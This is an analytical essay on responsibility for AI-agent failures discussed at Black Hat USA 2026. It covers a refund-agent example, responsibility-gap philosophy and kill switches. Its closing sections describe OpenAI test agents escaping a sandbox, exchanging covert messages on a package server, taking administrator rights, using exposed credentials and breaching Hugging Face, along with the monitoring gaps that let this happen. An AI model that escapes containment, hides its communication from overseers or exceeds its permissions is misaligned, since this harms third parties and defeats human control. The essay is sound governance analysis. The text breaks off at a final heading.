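# Black Hat USA 2026 and responsibility for security failures caused by AI agents

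## Black Hat USA 2026 and the question of responsibility

Black Hat USA is a computer security conference held every August in Las Vegas. The event series began in 1997, according to its organiser, Black Hat (2026), and the 29th anniversary meeting ran from 1 to 6 August 2026 at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center. Training courses took up the first four days, and over 100 peer-reviewed talks, called Briefings, followed on 5 and 6 August. *A Loud Floor and a Quiet Gap*, by two analysts at the research firm Futurum, puts attendance at more than 23,000 (Montenegro and Ashley, 2026). Black Hat (2025) counted 20,000 the year before.

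Black Hat draws researchers, who present their findings, and heads of corporate security, who come to hear them and shop for products. Black Hat (2026) also announced one-day summits, to be held on 4 August, for security chiefs, investors, banks and hospitals, with speakers from the AI developer Anthropic, TD Bank and the US Department of Justice. US cyber officials gave the opening keynotes. EFF, the digital rights group, sends attorneys to help researchers who have legal worries about a talk.

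Security vendors also had a large presence at the conference. According to Black Hat's *The Business Hall*, more than 400 exhibitors took space in the hall, and the programme included over 120 sponsored sessions alongside the peer-reviewed talks. In its pitch to sponsors for 2027, Black Hat (2026) offers "more qualified opportunities", meaning sales leads, and help with "establishing thought leadership", which roughly means becoming the firm whose account of a problem the rest of the trade repeats. Montenegro and Ashley put investment in start-ups that secure AI agents at well over $700 million in the week around the show.

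A company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents has a reason to say that nobody is monitoring them. Some of the people who report on the conference also have financial ties to the companies they cover. Futurum does paid work for companies that its analysts wrote about. Jason English, who covered the exhibition in SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026), disclosed that several of the firms he described were his clients and that the event had covered his cost of attending. These interests don't make any claim false, but agreement among speakers at Black Hat is weaker evidence than agreement among people whose interests conflict. A remark that might annoy the speaker's own customers deserves some extra weight, such as Montenegro and Ashley's observation that very little on the exhibition floor dealt with whose authority an agent acts on or how a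 human stays accountable for it.

### ESET and the two-part thesis

Tony Anscombe works for one of these vendors, ESET, which makes security software. The company began in Bratislava in 1992, according to *About Us* on WeLiveSecurity, ESET's own news and comment site. It is still privately owned and reported revenue of €733 million for 2025 (ESET, 2026). Anscombe is its Chief Security Evangelist, a public speaking and writing role. According to his RSA Conference profile, *Tony Anscombe*, he started as a programmer in finance and has more than 30 years of experience in the security industry.

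Anscombe's article on the conference appeared on WeLiveSecurity in August 2026. Its thesis has two parts:

- Organisations are adopting AI faster than they are putting controls around it. A control is any measure that prevents, limits, records or stops what a system can do.
- People set the agents their tasks and limits, so people must answer for what the agents do.

ESET has a direct stake in the claim about controls. On 3 August ESET (2026) announced features, due on 30 September, that inspect the components an agent downloads and block an agent that acts outside the expected scope of its task. Anscombe gave no figures for the lag. He relied on what he had heard from other speakers, chiefly David Weston of Microsoft, and on his own view.

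One can accept either part without the other. A company might run an agent with hardly any controls and still accept the blame at once when it fails, while another might have excellent controls but a contract that leaves its customers with nobody to pursue. "Must answer" is also ambiguous. It can mean that existing law already makes somebody answer, or that somebody ought to answer but may currently escape doing so. The second reading fits Anscombe better because he was urging people to take responsibility, but a court ruling that a company was liable all along would bear mainly on the first.

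### What an agent is, by way of a refund

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and permissions so that it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising government guidance on agents, lists the other parts as a stream of input, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and a stream of output. Montenegro and Ashley found vendors at the show using the word "agent" for coding assistants, features inside business applications and processes that run unattended on a laptop.

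An online marketplace might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. Software around the model passes it the message, the refund policy and a list of available tools. The model produces a request to look up the order, and the software runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then produces a request to refund $60, and the payment system pays it without anyone having looked at the lamp or the request.

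The payment system pays because the request comes from an account that can issue refunds. If the engineer who set up the agent ran it under a customer service supervisor's login, the agent has inherited permissions, meaning it can do whatever the supervisor can do, including things that refunds never require, such as changing a seller's bank details. The payment log will also show the supervisor's name. A more careful engineer would give the agent its own account, known as an agent identity, that can issue refunds of up to $100 and do nothing else. Security people call this least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its present task needs.

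Conventional refund software also moves money without human approval, but it follows a rule written by a programmer (if the courier marks the parcel as lost and the price is under $100, pay), which anyone with access to the code can read and test. No one writes the rule that connects a particular message to an agent's decision to pay a refund. The model's output depends on the wording of the text it receives, some of which comes from strangers. For repetitive tasks, there may be safer choices than an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions, including eliminating low-value processes. A marketplace that chose an agent when the plain rule would have been enough can later be asked about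 that decision.

Weston's comparison at the conference, between an agent and an employee, is closer. A refund clerk also logs in, uses tools and exercises some judgement. But the clerk has a job and savings to lose. A manager can question or dismiss the clerk, and a prosecutor can charge one who steals. An agent has nothing to lose, and its explanation of a bad refund is further model output, which may not match what led to the payment. A clerk who misreads the policy might make a few dozen bad refunds before a colleague notices, while an agent could make thousands overnight.

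### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a courier emails the marketplace on a Friday night to report that one of its lorries has overturned, and the refund agent treats the email as grounds to refund every order the courier carried that week. These include 400 undamaged orders at $100 each, so by Monday $40,000 has wrongly left the sellers' balances. Each refund was within the $100 limit, so even the careful engineer's settings would have allowed it. Montenegro and Ashley made the general point that such limits control which actions an agent can take but don't determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

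A person is responsible for something if they had both the duty and the power to bring it about or prevent it. The engineer had both if capping total daily payouts was part of the job. The head of customer service also had both, and could have required a person to approve any large batch of refunds.

The accountable party is the named person or body that must explain the outcome and bear its consequences. If the marketplace has made its operations director the owner of the refund process, she must answer to the board and the sellers, even if she never worked on the agent. A company that names someone who had no power over the agent's settings creates a scapegoat and leaves the settings unchanged.

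Liability is a legal obligation to pay for a harm, repair it or be punished for it. If the marketplace's contract promises to reimburse sellers for any mistaken refund, the marketplace owes them $40,000 even if no one there was careless. If the contract excludes such losses, the sellers may get nothing even if the marketplace's staff were plainly at fault, unless a court sets the exclusion aside.

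### Two kinds of accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when an agent causes harm and no one can identify the person or body that should answer for it, or make them answer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) used the phrase before the conference, when it announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents, alongside "emergent behaviors", roughly meaning behaviours that nobody designed. These two risks correspond to two ways a gap can open.

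An assignment gap exists when an organisation has not given anyone the job of answering for an agent. At the marketplace, customer service assumed that the engineers were watching the agent, the engineers assumed that the security team was, and the security team had never heard of it. Analysts at Forrester (2026) saw a similar problem on a larger scale at Black Hat, where AI security, AI governance and general technology governance blurred together all week, leaving it unclear who owns the problem of agents that drift from their authorised purpose. Management can close an assignment gap with fairly routine measures. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, and the section on making humans "meaningfully accountable" begins with a clear allocation of responsibilities inside and outside the organisation.

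A foresight gap is harder to close. Here the marketplace did assign an owner, tested the agent on thousands of old messages and set sensible limits, but the agent still did something that no reasonable person would have expected or could have stopped in time. Punishing the owner looks unfair and may not prevent the next failure.

Sceptics can reply that foresight gaps are rarer than they look. In law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm, and the exact route to it usually matters less. Nobody at the marketplace could have predicted the overturned lorry, but they could have expected a batch of mistaken refunds. Official warnings about emergent behaviour will also make it harder for a company to plead surprise. Sceptics can add that whoever releases an unpredictable system has chosen the unpredictability. That seems right,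 but it makes the company answerable for deciding to deploy the system, which may deserve a milder response than deciding to take $40,000 from its sellers. The foresight gap is therefore the hard case for Anscombe's claim that people must answer, whereas an assignment gap arises only because people failed to organise themselves.

### The parties who might answer

At least five parties could have to answer for the refunds, and each has something to say in its own defence.

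| Party | In the refund case | Why it might answer | Its likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds or trains the model | The AI company that supplies the model | It could have tested how the model handles ambiguous messages and warned its customers | It sold a general product and chose neither the task nor the access |
| Deployer: puts the agent to work and gives it tasks and access | The marketplace | It preferred an agent to a plain rule, and it keeps the savings | It relied on the developer's assurances |
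| Person who set the task | The supervisor who wrote the instructions | Clearer wording might have prevented the mistake | The supervisor had no say over the agent's access |
| Tool supplier | The payment company | It could have paused an abnormal run of refunds | Every request was valid and came from an authorised account |
| Victim with weak defences | A seller who had switched off refund alerts | An alert might have cut the loss | The seller did not choose the agent, and carelessness is a lesser fault than causing the harm |

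Several of these parties may be responsible at once, in different shares, and one organisation can fill more than one row. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the summer of 2026, when its agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face without any human prompting them to, according to the summary in *AI agents are teaming up. People should too* (Fowler, 2026). Firms that sell agent controls sell mostly to deployers, so their speakers have a commercial reason to place responsibility on the deployer and say little about the developer and the tool supplier.

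### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Statements by conference speakers are good evidence of what the security industry believes, but poor evidence of how far controls have fallen behind. A detailed reconstruction of a single intrusion can establish who made which decision and what they knew at the time, but not how common such failures are. Studying more incidents helps a little in estimating how common they are and helps more in showing who takes the blame in practice, although any such set will lack the incidents that companies keep quiet.

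Surveys come closest to measuring the lag, but respondents can report only what they have noticed, and many surveys are published as marketing. SecurityWeek included one such survey, a poll of 250 IT and security professionals, in its round-up of vendor announcements from the show. Engineering work is relevant to the claim that people must answer for agents' actions, because if a company can, at a tolerable cost, trace an action to the person who authorised it, the company has chosen to accept any assignment gap.

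There are several kinds of legal evidence. Criminal liability mostly depends on a person's state of mind, so criminal law tests whether anyone can be punished for an act that no human intended, perhaps on the grounds of recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A lawsuit begins as a set of allegations, and a settlement can end it without any finding of fault. Statutes, contracts and insurance policies can establish who pays before anything goes wrong, in some cases regardless of whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The sellers can then recover their $40,000 even if there is a foresight gap and no one has explained why the agent issued the refunds.

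## What speakers at the conference said about who is responsible

### The officials and the dispute over regulation

Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued against regulating AI in a discussion on Tuesday 4 August with Misha Laskin, chief executive of the AI company Reflection AI. He said that a "regulatory regime" would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and would be obsolete 48 hours after it was adopted, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" through which the government and AI companies would share information. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that when a breach happened, that network would adapt and try to remedy it as quickly as possible.

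The 48-hour figure is an exaggeration, but the point is fair for rules that prescribe particular technical tests, because new models can quickly make a test outdated. It is much weaker against rules about who is responsible. A requirement that a company name an owner for every agent, or tell victims about a breach within a week, would not need rewriting each time a better model came out. Victims may also still have to pay for their losses even when a network repairs damage quickly.

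The administration does test some models, though participation is voluntary. A June executive order told national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, and the government can examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Nextgov reports that on the day Cairncross spoke, the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Cairncross promoted American open models in the same session. A developer can't shut down a copy of such a model that someone else has downloaded, so the deployer may be the only party with any control over an agent once it is running.

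In his WeLiveSecurity article, Anscombe was unimpressed by Cairncross's account of AI as an American achievement and thought the keynotes sounded like a party-political speech for the midterm elections. His only comment on regulation was that without some form of it, the boundaries on the use of AI "remain blurred". He did not say which boundaries he meant or who should draw them. His point is most convincing when applied to standards of care. A company wondering whether its refund agent needs a daily cap can read official guidance, but if no rule settles the matter, it may find out only when a court decides. Even without a specific rule, the general law on carelessness still applies to companies that use AI.

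Three more officials followed on a panel. Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, called for "ruthless prioritization". IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a report from a security advisory firm, summarises his reasoning that nobody can secure everything at once, so effort should go to whatever matters most for public health and safety, national security and the economy. GovCIO's *CISA Overhauls Federal Cyber Risk Model With New Directive* reports that he had already used the phrase about a directive to fix the highest-risk vulnerabilities within days rather than months. CISA also had major job losses in 2025, and Andersen told another Las Vegas audience just before the conference opened that the agency was prioritising every hour of its time, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

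Andersen was therefore talking about what to fix first, not who was to blame. Anscombe agreed with the ruthless approach. But it shifts work onto companies, because someone has to look after the systems that the government treats as low priority. Advisers at IANS think the administration's wider cyber strategy also places more responsibility on organisations as it moves away from regulation.

Discussing staffing, Katherine Sutton, the Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy, said that you don't want a paediatrician performing heart surgery. Anscombe, who recorded the remark, took it to mean that security teams lack the specialists they need. A shortage of specialists weakens the claim that a particular employee had the power to prevent a failure. It is a weaker defence for an employer that knew it lacked the specialists and went ahead with the work anyway. The FBI told the panel about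 more than 200 arrests in an operation called Riptide. Responsibility is easier to assign in those cases because the people arrested were suspected of taking part in cybercrime themselves.

### Weston's comparison with employees

The next morning, David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of agentic security, gave a keynote that Microsoft (2026) had announced as *The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap*. Anscombe's main takeaway from the conference was that AI agents authenticate (prove to a system which account they are using), use tools and inherit permissions much as staff do, but companies have not put them under the supervision and rules that would make them accountable. He attributed this point to several presenters, including Weston.

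Anscombe offered this as a summary and did not quote Weston directly. Other accounts of the keynote focus on software vulnerabilities. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) quotes Weston arguing that computer security has always relied on serious flaws being rare and expensive to find, and that AI is making them cheap to find. He said the volume of vulnerabilities was nine times what it had been in March. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), he recommended writing software in memory-safe languages, which rule out a common class of programming error, and using mathematical proof to check the most critical code. The comparison with employees does not appear in either account or in Forrester's summary of the keynote.

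Weston may well have made the comparison in passing, since his employer, Microsoft, was publishing similar warnings. In July Microsoft (2026) wrote that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent is acting under its own identity or a user's, and that the answer determines who is accountable when something goes wrong. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for governing agents, and advertises it with the warning that agents often operate outside the control of the teams accountable for risk (Microsoft, 2026). The remark is therefore second-hand evidence of a lag, and it comes from someone whose employer sells a remedy.

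It is also odd to call an agent accountable, because it has nothing to lose. Oversight of an agent can only make people accountable for it. Anscombe treats the two alike in his article when he asks for controls that hold both the technology and the humans behind it accountable.

Weston's main argument may matter more for responsibility than the remark about employees. When serious flaws were rare, a company could reasonably assume that a test environment would stay isolated. If AI can now find such flaws easily, a company that gives a capable agent a hard task in an environment isolated by ordinary software should expect the agent to find a way out. The harm is then easier to foresee, so surprise is a weaker excuse. But his remedy has limits. According to Forrester, Yan Shoshitaishvili told the conference a day later that attempts to rewrite critical software libraries in Rust, a memory-safe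 language, had not eliminated the bugs.

### OpenAI's lesson and Anscombe's

Also on 5 August, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace of OpenAI described how the company's agents had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting other systems, and breached Hugging Face. Dalton said that improvements in AI models should help defence more than offence, because otherwise every increase in intelligence favours the attacker (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). According to IANS, he advised investing in defensive agents that help with incident response, and finding and fixing flaws before an attacker gets to them.

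In a second article, on WeLiveSecurity (2026), Anscombe summed this up as a call for defensive automation to catch up with the offensive capabilities of OpenAI's technology. He himself concluded that the breach was "a human failing". In his view, nobody had fully defined the task's boundaries or the acceptable methods, and agents with possibly unrelated tasks were free to cooperate. He thought the agents should never have been able to create their own way of communicating without setting off alarms.

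His summary leaves out some of what OpenAI conceded. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the presenters called the attacks an urgent warning that model development needs stronger safeguards, and that Dalton said OpenAI had slowed its research and was dramatically increasing the monitoring of its agents. The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis, but the emphasis matters because much of Dalton's advice called for work by other organisations, including potential victims.

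The presenters also called the agents' conduct an "unintended side effect", a phrase that Forrester said "landed badly". Its analysts replied that the agents' incentives, tools and environment had produced effects that the designers had not modelled. "Unintended" describes only what OpenAI wanted, and people can be responsible for harm they didn't intend. Some weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept the emphasis on defence in *The Defender's Window*, a post that begins by treating the incident as a preview of what typical attackers will soon be able to do. This reading also suits OpenAI commercially, because it sells models that defenders might use.

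Anscombe thinks both conclusions can hold. Organisations need to control their own agents, and they also need to prepare for attackers who deliberately remove such controls. That seems right as advice on prevention, because a company can do both. But it doesn't help decide how to divide the loss when a badly controlled agent gets into a badly defended company. The phrase "a human failing" also doesn't identify who failed. Anscombe mentions that the person who set up the experiment had forgotten to provide a file the agents needed. That was a failing, but it would be strange to blame a breach at another company on that alone.

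Another difficulty with OpenAI's advice is that a defensive agent able to isolate a server can also take down a business by mistake, and somebody has to answer for that. *The bots are teaming up. People should, too* (Fowler, 2026) reports that fear of "breaking something" has made organisations slow to deploy defensive agents. Levi Gundert, chief security and intelligence officer at the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, told Fowler that they have no choice but to deploy them, because defenders have six to 12 months before attacks overwhelm them. Alissa Abdullah of Mastercard, which owns Recorded Future, described companies racing to be first with AI while they still had baseline problems to fix. Her observation supports Anscombe's claim that adoption has outpaced control, and Gundert's comments show that some of the pressure to adopt comes from security people themselves.

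### Answering for an agent without approving every step

Analysts who covered the conference said that people can answer for agents without approving everything the agents do. theCUBE Research's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) argues that someone in the organisation must own each agent's business purpose and authority, but need not approve each action, since that would remove much of the speed that makes agents useful. Its companion piece, *What Black Hat 2026 Revealed About the Future of Security Operations* (2026), adds that requiring approval for every action only moves the bottleneck. The firm prefers thresholds based on consequences, so that an agent might create a support ticket freely but need approval to delete live data. TheCUBE is a paid media partner of Black Hat, but practitioners said much the same on this point. Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, told a session covered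 by IANS that a supervisory monitoring layer can evaluate an agent's requests for more access without a person approving every step.

The marketplace's operations director could let $60 refunds through, require a person to approve any batch above $5,000, and remain accountable for both. According to theCUBE Research, delegating execution to software "does not transfer that responsibility".

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the idea a philosophical foundation in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They describe the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining low-priority requests. She gains little by delegating if she has to approve each email, but she will miss what matters to her if she only reviews totals now and then. They propose that she write down her rules, values and conditions for escalation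 before the agent starts, let it work, then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. After a week, she might find that the agent has been pushing aside students' requests for supervision. She had never written that students come first because any human assistant in her group would have known it, and she could not have spotted the problem from a single declined meeting.

The weak point is the choice of thresholds, because an owner who approves only dangerous actions has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Forrester points out that agents can cause harm through a series of steps, none of which looks malicious. The courier's email led to 400 refunds that each looked ordinary. A $5,000 batch limit would have caught them if the agent had issued them together, but perhaps not if it had spread them over the weekend. The director would then have to defend her choice of limit,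 which she controlled, even though she never saw the refunds.

### From setting the task to full responsibility

Anscombe argues that humans set AI's tasks and guardrails and that the technology is within our control, so "we need to take full responsibility for it". He gives too little support for each step of this argument.

A person can set an agent's task without controlling how the agent carries it out. The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that an agent will do "whatever it needs to do or whatever it can do" to accomplish its task, and that some of this may be rogue behaviour. Guardrails exclude only the unwanted methods that somebody thought of or managed to block. Anscombe's second article also weakens his first premise, because he warns there that agents working together may influence one another and change the original task. In that case, people may not have set the task that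 the agents end up carrying out.

The word "we" is also a problem, because no single party controlled the whole refund agent. If everyone is said to be responsible, a seller who has lost $100 has no specific person or company to call.

"Full" could mean that people are no less responsible because software took part, which is an attractive reading because the agent can't be responsible itself. It could also mean that the people involved must together bear all the blame for any harm. The second reading doesn't follow from the first, because some harm may be nobody's fault, as when lightning strikes a warehouse that had a proper lightning rod. Philosophers have long asked whether harm done by an autonomous machine can also be nobody's fault.

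### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that it is just to hold a person responsible only if she had suitable control over what happened, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.

He argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual determines who had control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and someone who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. A person who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because exploding is not part of anyone's understanding of how candles work.

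This arrangement does not work for a learning machine, because the machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory and no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films each stretch of ground it crosses, stores the image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to do so. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias argues that neither person had enough control to deserve the blame, so nobody is responsible. He says society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

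Matthias's gap is close to the foresight gap, in which a careful owner could neither have expected nor stopped the harm. Two of his other points fit modern agents well. An agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault only much later, and supervision becomes impossible when a machine works too fast or has more information than its supervisor. His account fits many agents imperfectly, because they run on models whose parameters stay fixed while they work, and they adapt instead to the messages, files and notes they come across. OpenAI's agents fit more closely. IANS reports that the incident began during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that Matthias singled out because errors are unavoidable in it.

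That last point also counts against Matthias, because a developer who knows that errors are certain can arrange for them to happen where they do little damage. He anticipates part of this objection. He replies that a statistical fact about a machine's performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warning of its dangers, but treats this as a separate question, though it may be the one that matters to a victim. He also discusses moral responsibility and legal liability mostly together, although liability doesn't always require fault.

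### Replies to the argument

Several replies focus on what people did before the harm occurred. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless only if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, an article on medical AI, the knowledge condition for responsibility covers what someone "should know or reasonably be expected to know". By that standard, a deployer who never tested an agent can't use the resulting ignorance as a defence. These points narrow the responsibility gap considerably but don't close it, because a careful deployer can still be unlucky.

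*The Start Button Problem* (2025) tries to close it altogether. The paper argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person had control, because he could have chosen not to activate it. This shows that he controlled whether to take the risk, but not that taking it was wrong. A surgeon also chooses to operate, and we don't blame her every time a patient dies during surgery. The argument is strongest against people who started an agent knowing, or with good reason to know, that it might escape its limits.

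In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility a red herring. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people struggle in very similar ways to know and control what they are doing. We still hold one another responsible, so imperfect knowledge and control can't be enough to excuse the people behind an AI system. One could object that nobody at the company running an agent owns its odd inferences in the way a person owns even their muddled motives.

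The most useful reply for Anscombe's purposes comes from Baum and colleagues, who distinguish being answerable for harm from being at fault for it. On their account, a person who puts an agent to work has a duty, as part of that role, to guard against the harm it might do, much as a driver must guard against collisions. If harm follows, she is answerable regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She must give reasons for what happened, but nobody has to show that she deserves punishment. If no one can properly oversee an agent, her duty is to hold off deploying it, an option Matthias thought unrealistic. The deployer that appoints her and the provider of the system have separate duties.

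"Full responsibility" is easier to defend if it means answerability of this kind. Anscombe can then accept that the next failure may surprise a careful owner and still insist that the owner explain it. But an explanation alone doesn't get the sellers their $40,000 back, and it may not satisfy them.

Some philosophers doubt that every gap needs closing. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that a gap can sometimes be welcome because it spares people from choosing between options that are all morally bad. A gap may be welcome when a hospital must decide who gets the last ventilator, but it is hard to see why one would be welcome after a security breach, where nobody faced a tragic choice and the company could have configured its systems better. Contrary to most of the replies, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that accountability is impossible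 in groups of people and agents under formally specified conditions. The proof applies to a particular company only if its arrangements meet those conditions, which the company can to some extent avoid by limiting what its agents may do together.

### Switching it off

Anscombe says the simple fallback for technology that isn't under control is to "switch it off" and give it a new task with the correct controls in place. This assumes that somebody notices the problem. According to Forrester, none of the agents' activity triggered an alert in OpenAI's own monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the activity because the agents overloaded a file repository and caused an outage.

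OpenAI then did roughly what Anscombe recommends. It cleared out the agents' messages, patched the flaw they had used and resumed training with what his second article describes as new guardrails. Two days later, Axios reports, the agents had rebuilt their message board using a completely different mechanism, and the breach of Hugging Face followed. Stopping an agent does limited good if the people restarting it misunderstand how it got out. A proper kill switch, meaning a tested way to stop an agent and revoke its access quickly, would also have to deal with any stolen credentials and leftover notes.

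Only the party running an agent can switch it off. Hugging Face could revoke the access OpenAI's agents had gained, but it could not stop them. A week before the conference, in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), former CISA director Chris Krebs asked company boards whether they could spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they could shut it down fast. These questions apply both to companies that run agents and to companies whose systems agents break into.

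Someone also needs the authority to act. Suppose a support worker at the marketplace spots the odd refunds on Saturday morning. Stopping the agent would hold up every genuine refund until Monday, and nobody has told her whether she may do it, so she sends an email and waits. ISG Research (2026), another firm of analysts that covered the conference, says that every autonomous system needs both an owner and a "revocation path", a way of withdrawing its access. There may be nobody to receive her email if the agent's owner has moved on. theCUBE Research warns of such orphaned agents, which keep their access after the responsible employee has changed jobs or left.

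Anscombe partly repaired the argument in his second article, which calls for monitoring and an automated way to stop an agent that misbehaves. The incidents also prompted a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act" in Congress, as noted in Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Automation removes the wait for a human decision on Saturday morning, but somebody still has to decide beforehand what counts as misbehaviour and take responsibility if the switch halts legitimate work. The decision also gets harder as a company comes to depend on the agent. The marketplace could return to its plain refund rule within the hour if it had kept the old software running, but if it had dismissed the refund clerks and deleted the code, switching off the agent would stop all refunds.

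## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: who decided what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody told the agents to do this, but people chose the test, the models and the safeguards, and OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the intrusion began. The main source for what the staff saw and decided is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, three weeks after its talk at Black Hat.

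### The choices behind the test

OpenAI chose to run ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that cybersecurity researchers built to measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text, called a flag.

OpenAI also chose the models. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had no plans to release it.

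The company then reduced the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in July that, to measure the models' capabilities, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the classifiers that normally block such work. That is a sensible way to run such a test, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every task.

It is harder to see why OpenAI didn't run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors already covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. A monitor that only reads would not have spoiled the measurement. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that removing behavioural safeguards should have made OpenAI rely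 more on network isolation, live monitoring and automatic shutdown. In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out through unknown flaws in another company's software.

OpenAI also set the agents' budgets. Its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and some had enough budget to keep working for days. OpenAI later found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox.

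METR reports ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. METR describes this as unintentional, a result of how hard such flaws are to judge. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The 22% can be lower than ExploitGym's estimate because OpenAI's scoring checked only whether an agent had the right flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by another route.

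Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to give agents impossible work, but the company had the record of failures before the incident. A scoring system that checks only for the flag also gives an agent no credit for reporting a broken task and stopping. OpenAI attributes all of these choices to the company as a whole and does not name the people who made them.

### Three warnings and a restart

The first warning came in late May. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on a shared server that supplied their software packages, and by 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the server for messages and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told.

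Also on 26 May, agents in another research project created pages on Hugging Face using login tokens that its users had exposed publicly. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, and nothing in its account suggests that the internal team knew about it. The incident still makes the later harm easier to foresee, because OpenAI's agents had already used strangers' credentials at Hugging Face.

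The second warning was an alert on Saturday 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason, though hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking. It is also unclear who received the advice and had the authority to reject it. The agents had gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June, and they kept them for another week after the alert.

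Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server offline. The next day, responders found that agents had taken it over. Staff responded to this third warning much more strongly than before. They shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw the agents had used. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software.

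On 5 July, the OpenAI leaders handling the incident still didn't grasp that the agents had been running a message board, or why it mattered. The responders had identified the board on 27 June, and the internal team had seen it in May. The leaders treated the problem as a break-in to one server and repaired that server. They didn't change the research model, which OpenAI had trained while agents were using the board and had, in places, rewarded for similar behaviour.

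OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, according to METR. The first of the agents METR studied began work at about 21:00 UTC. OpenAI dates the first successful internet access after the rebuild to 00:06, roughly three hours later. Agents had a new message board by the end of that day.

The restart is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. The on-call staff had one alert to interpret, perhaps under time pressure. Whoever approved the restart knew that agents in these tests had just taken over a server, and no emergency required the tests to resume within two days. If that person had asked colleagues about earlier incidents, they might have heard about those in both May and June.

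On 26 August OpenAI published two judgements of these failures. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter summary it wrote "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that staff had a duty to respond earlier, as well as the ability. Most news coverage, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, repeated the weaker "could have".

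### The intrusion and the search for its source

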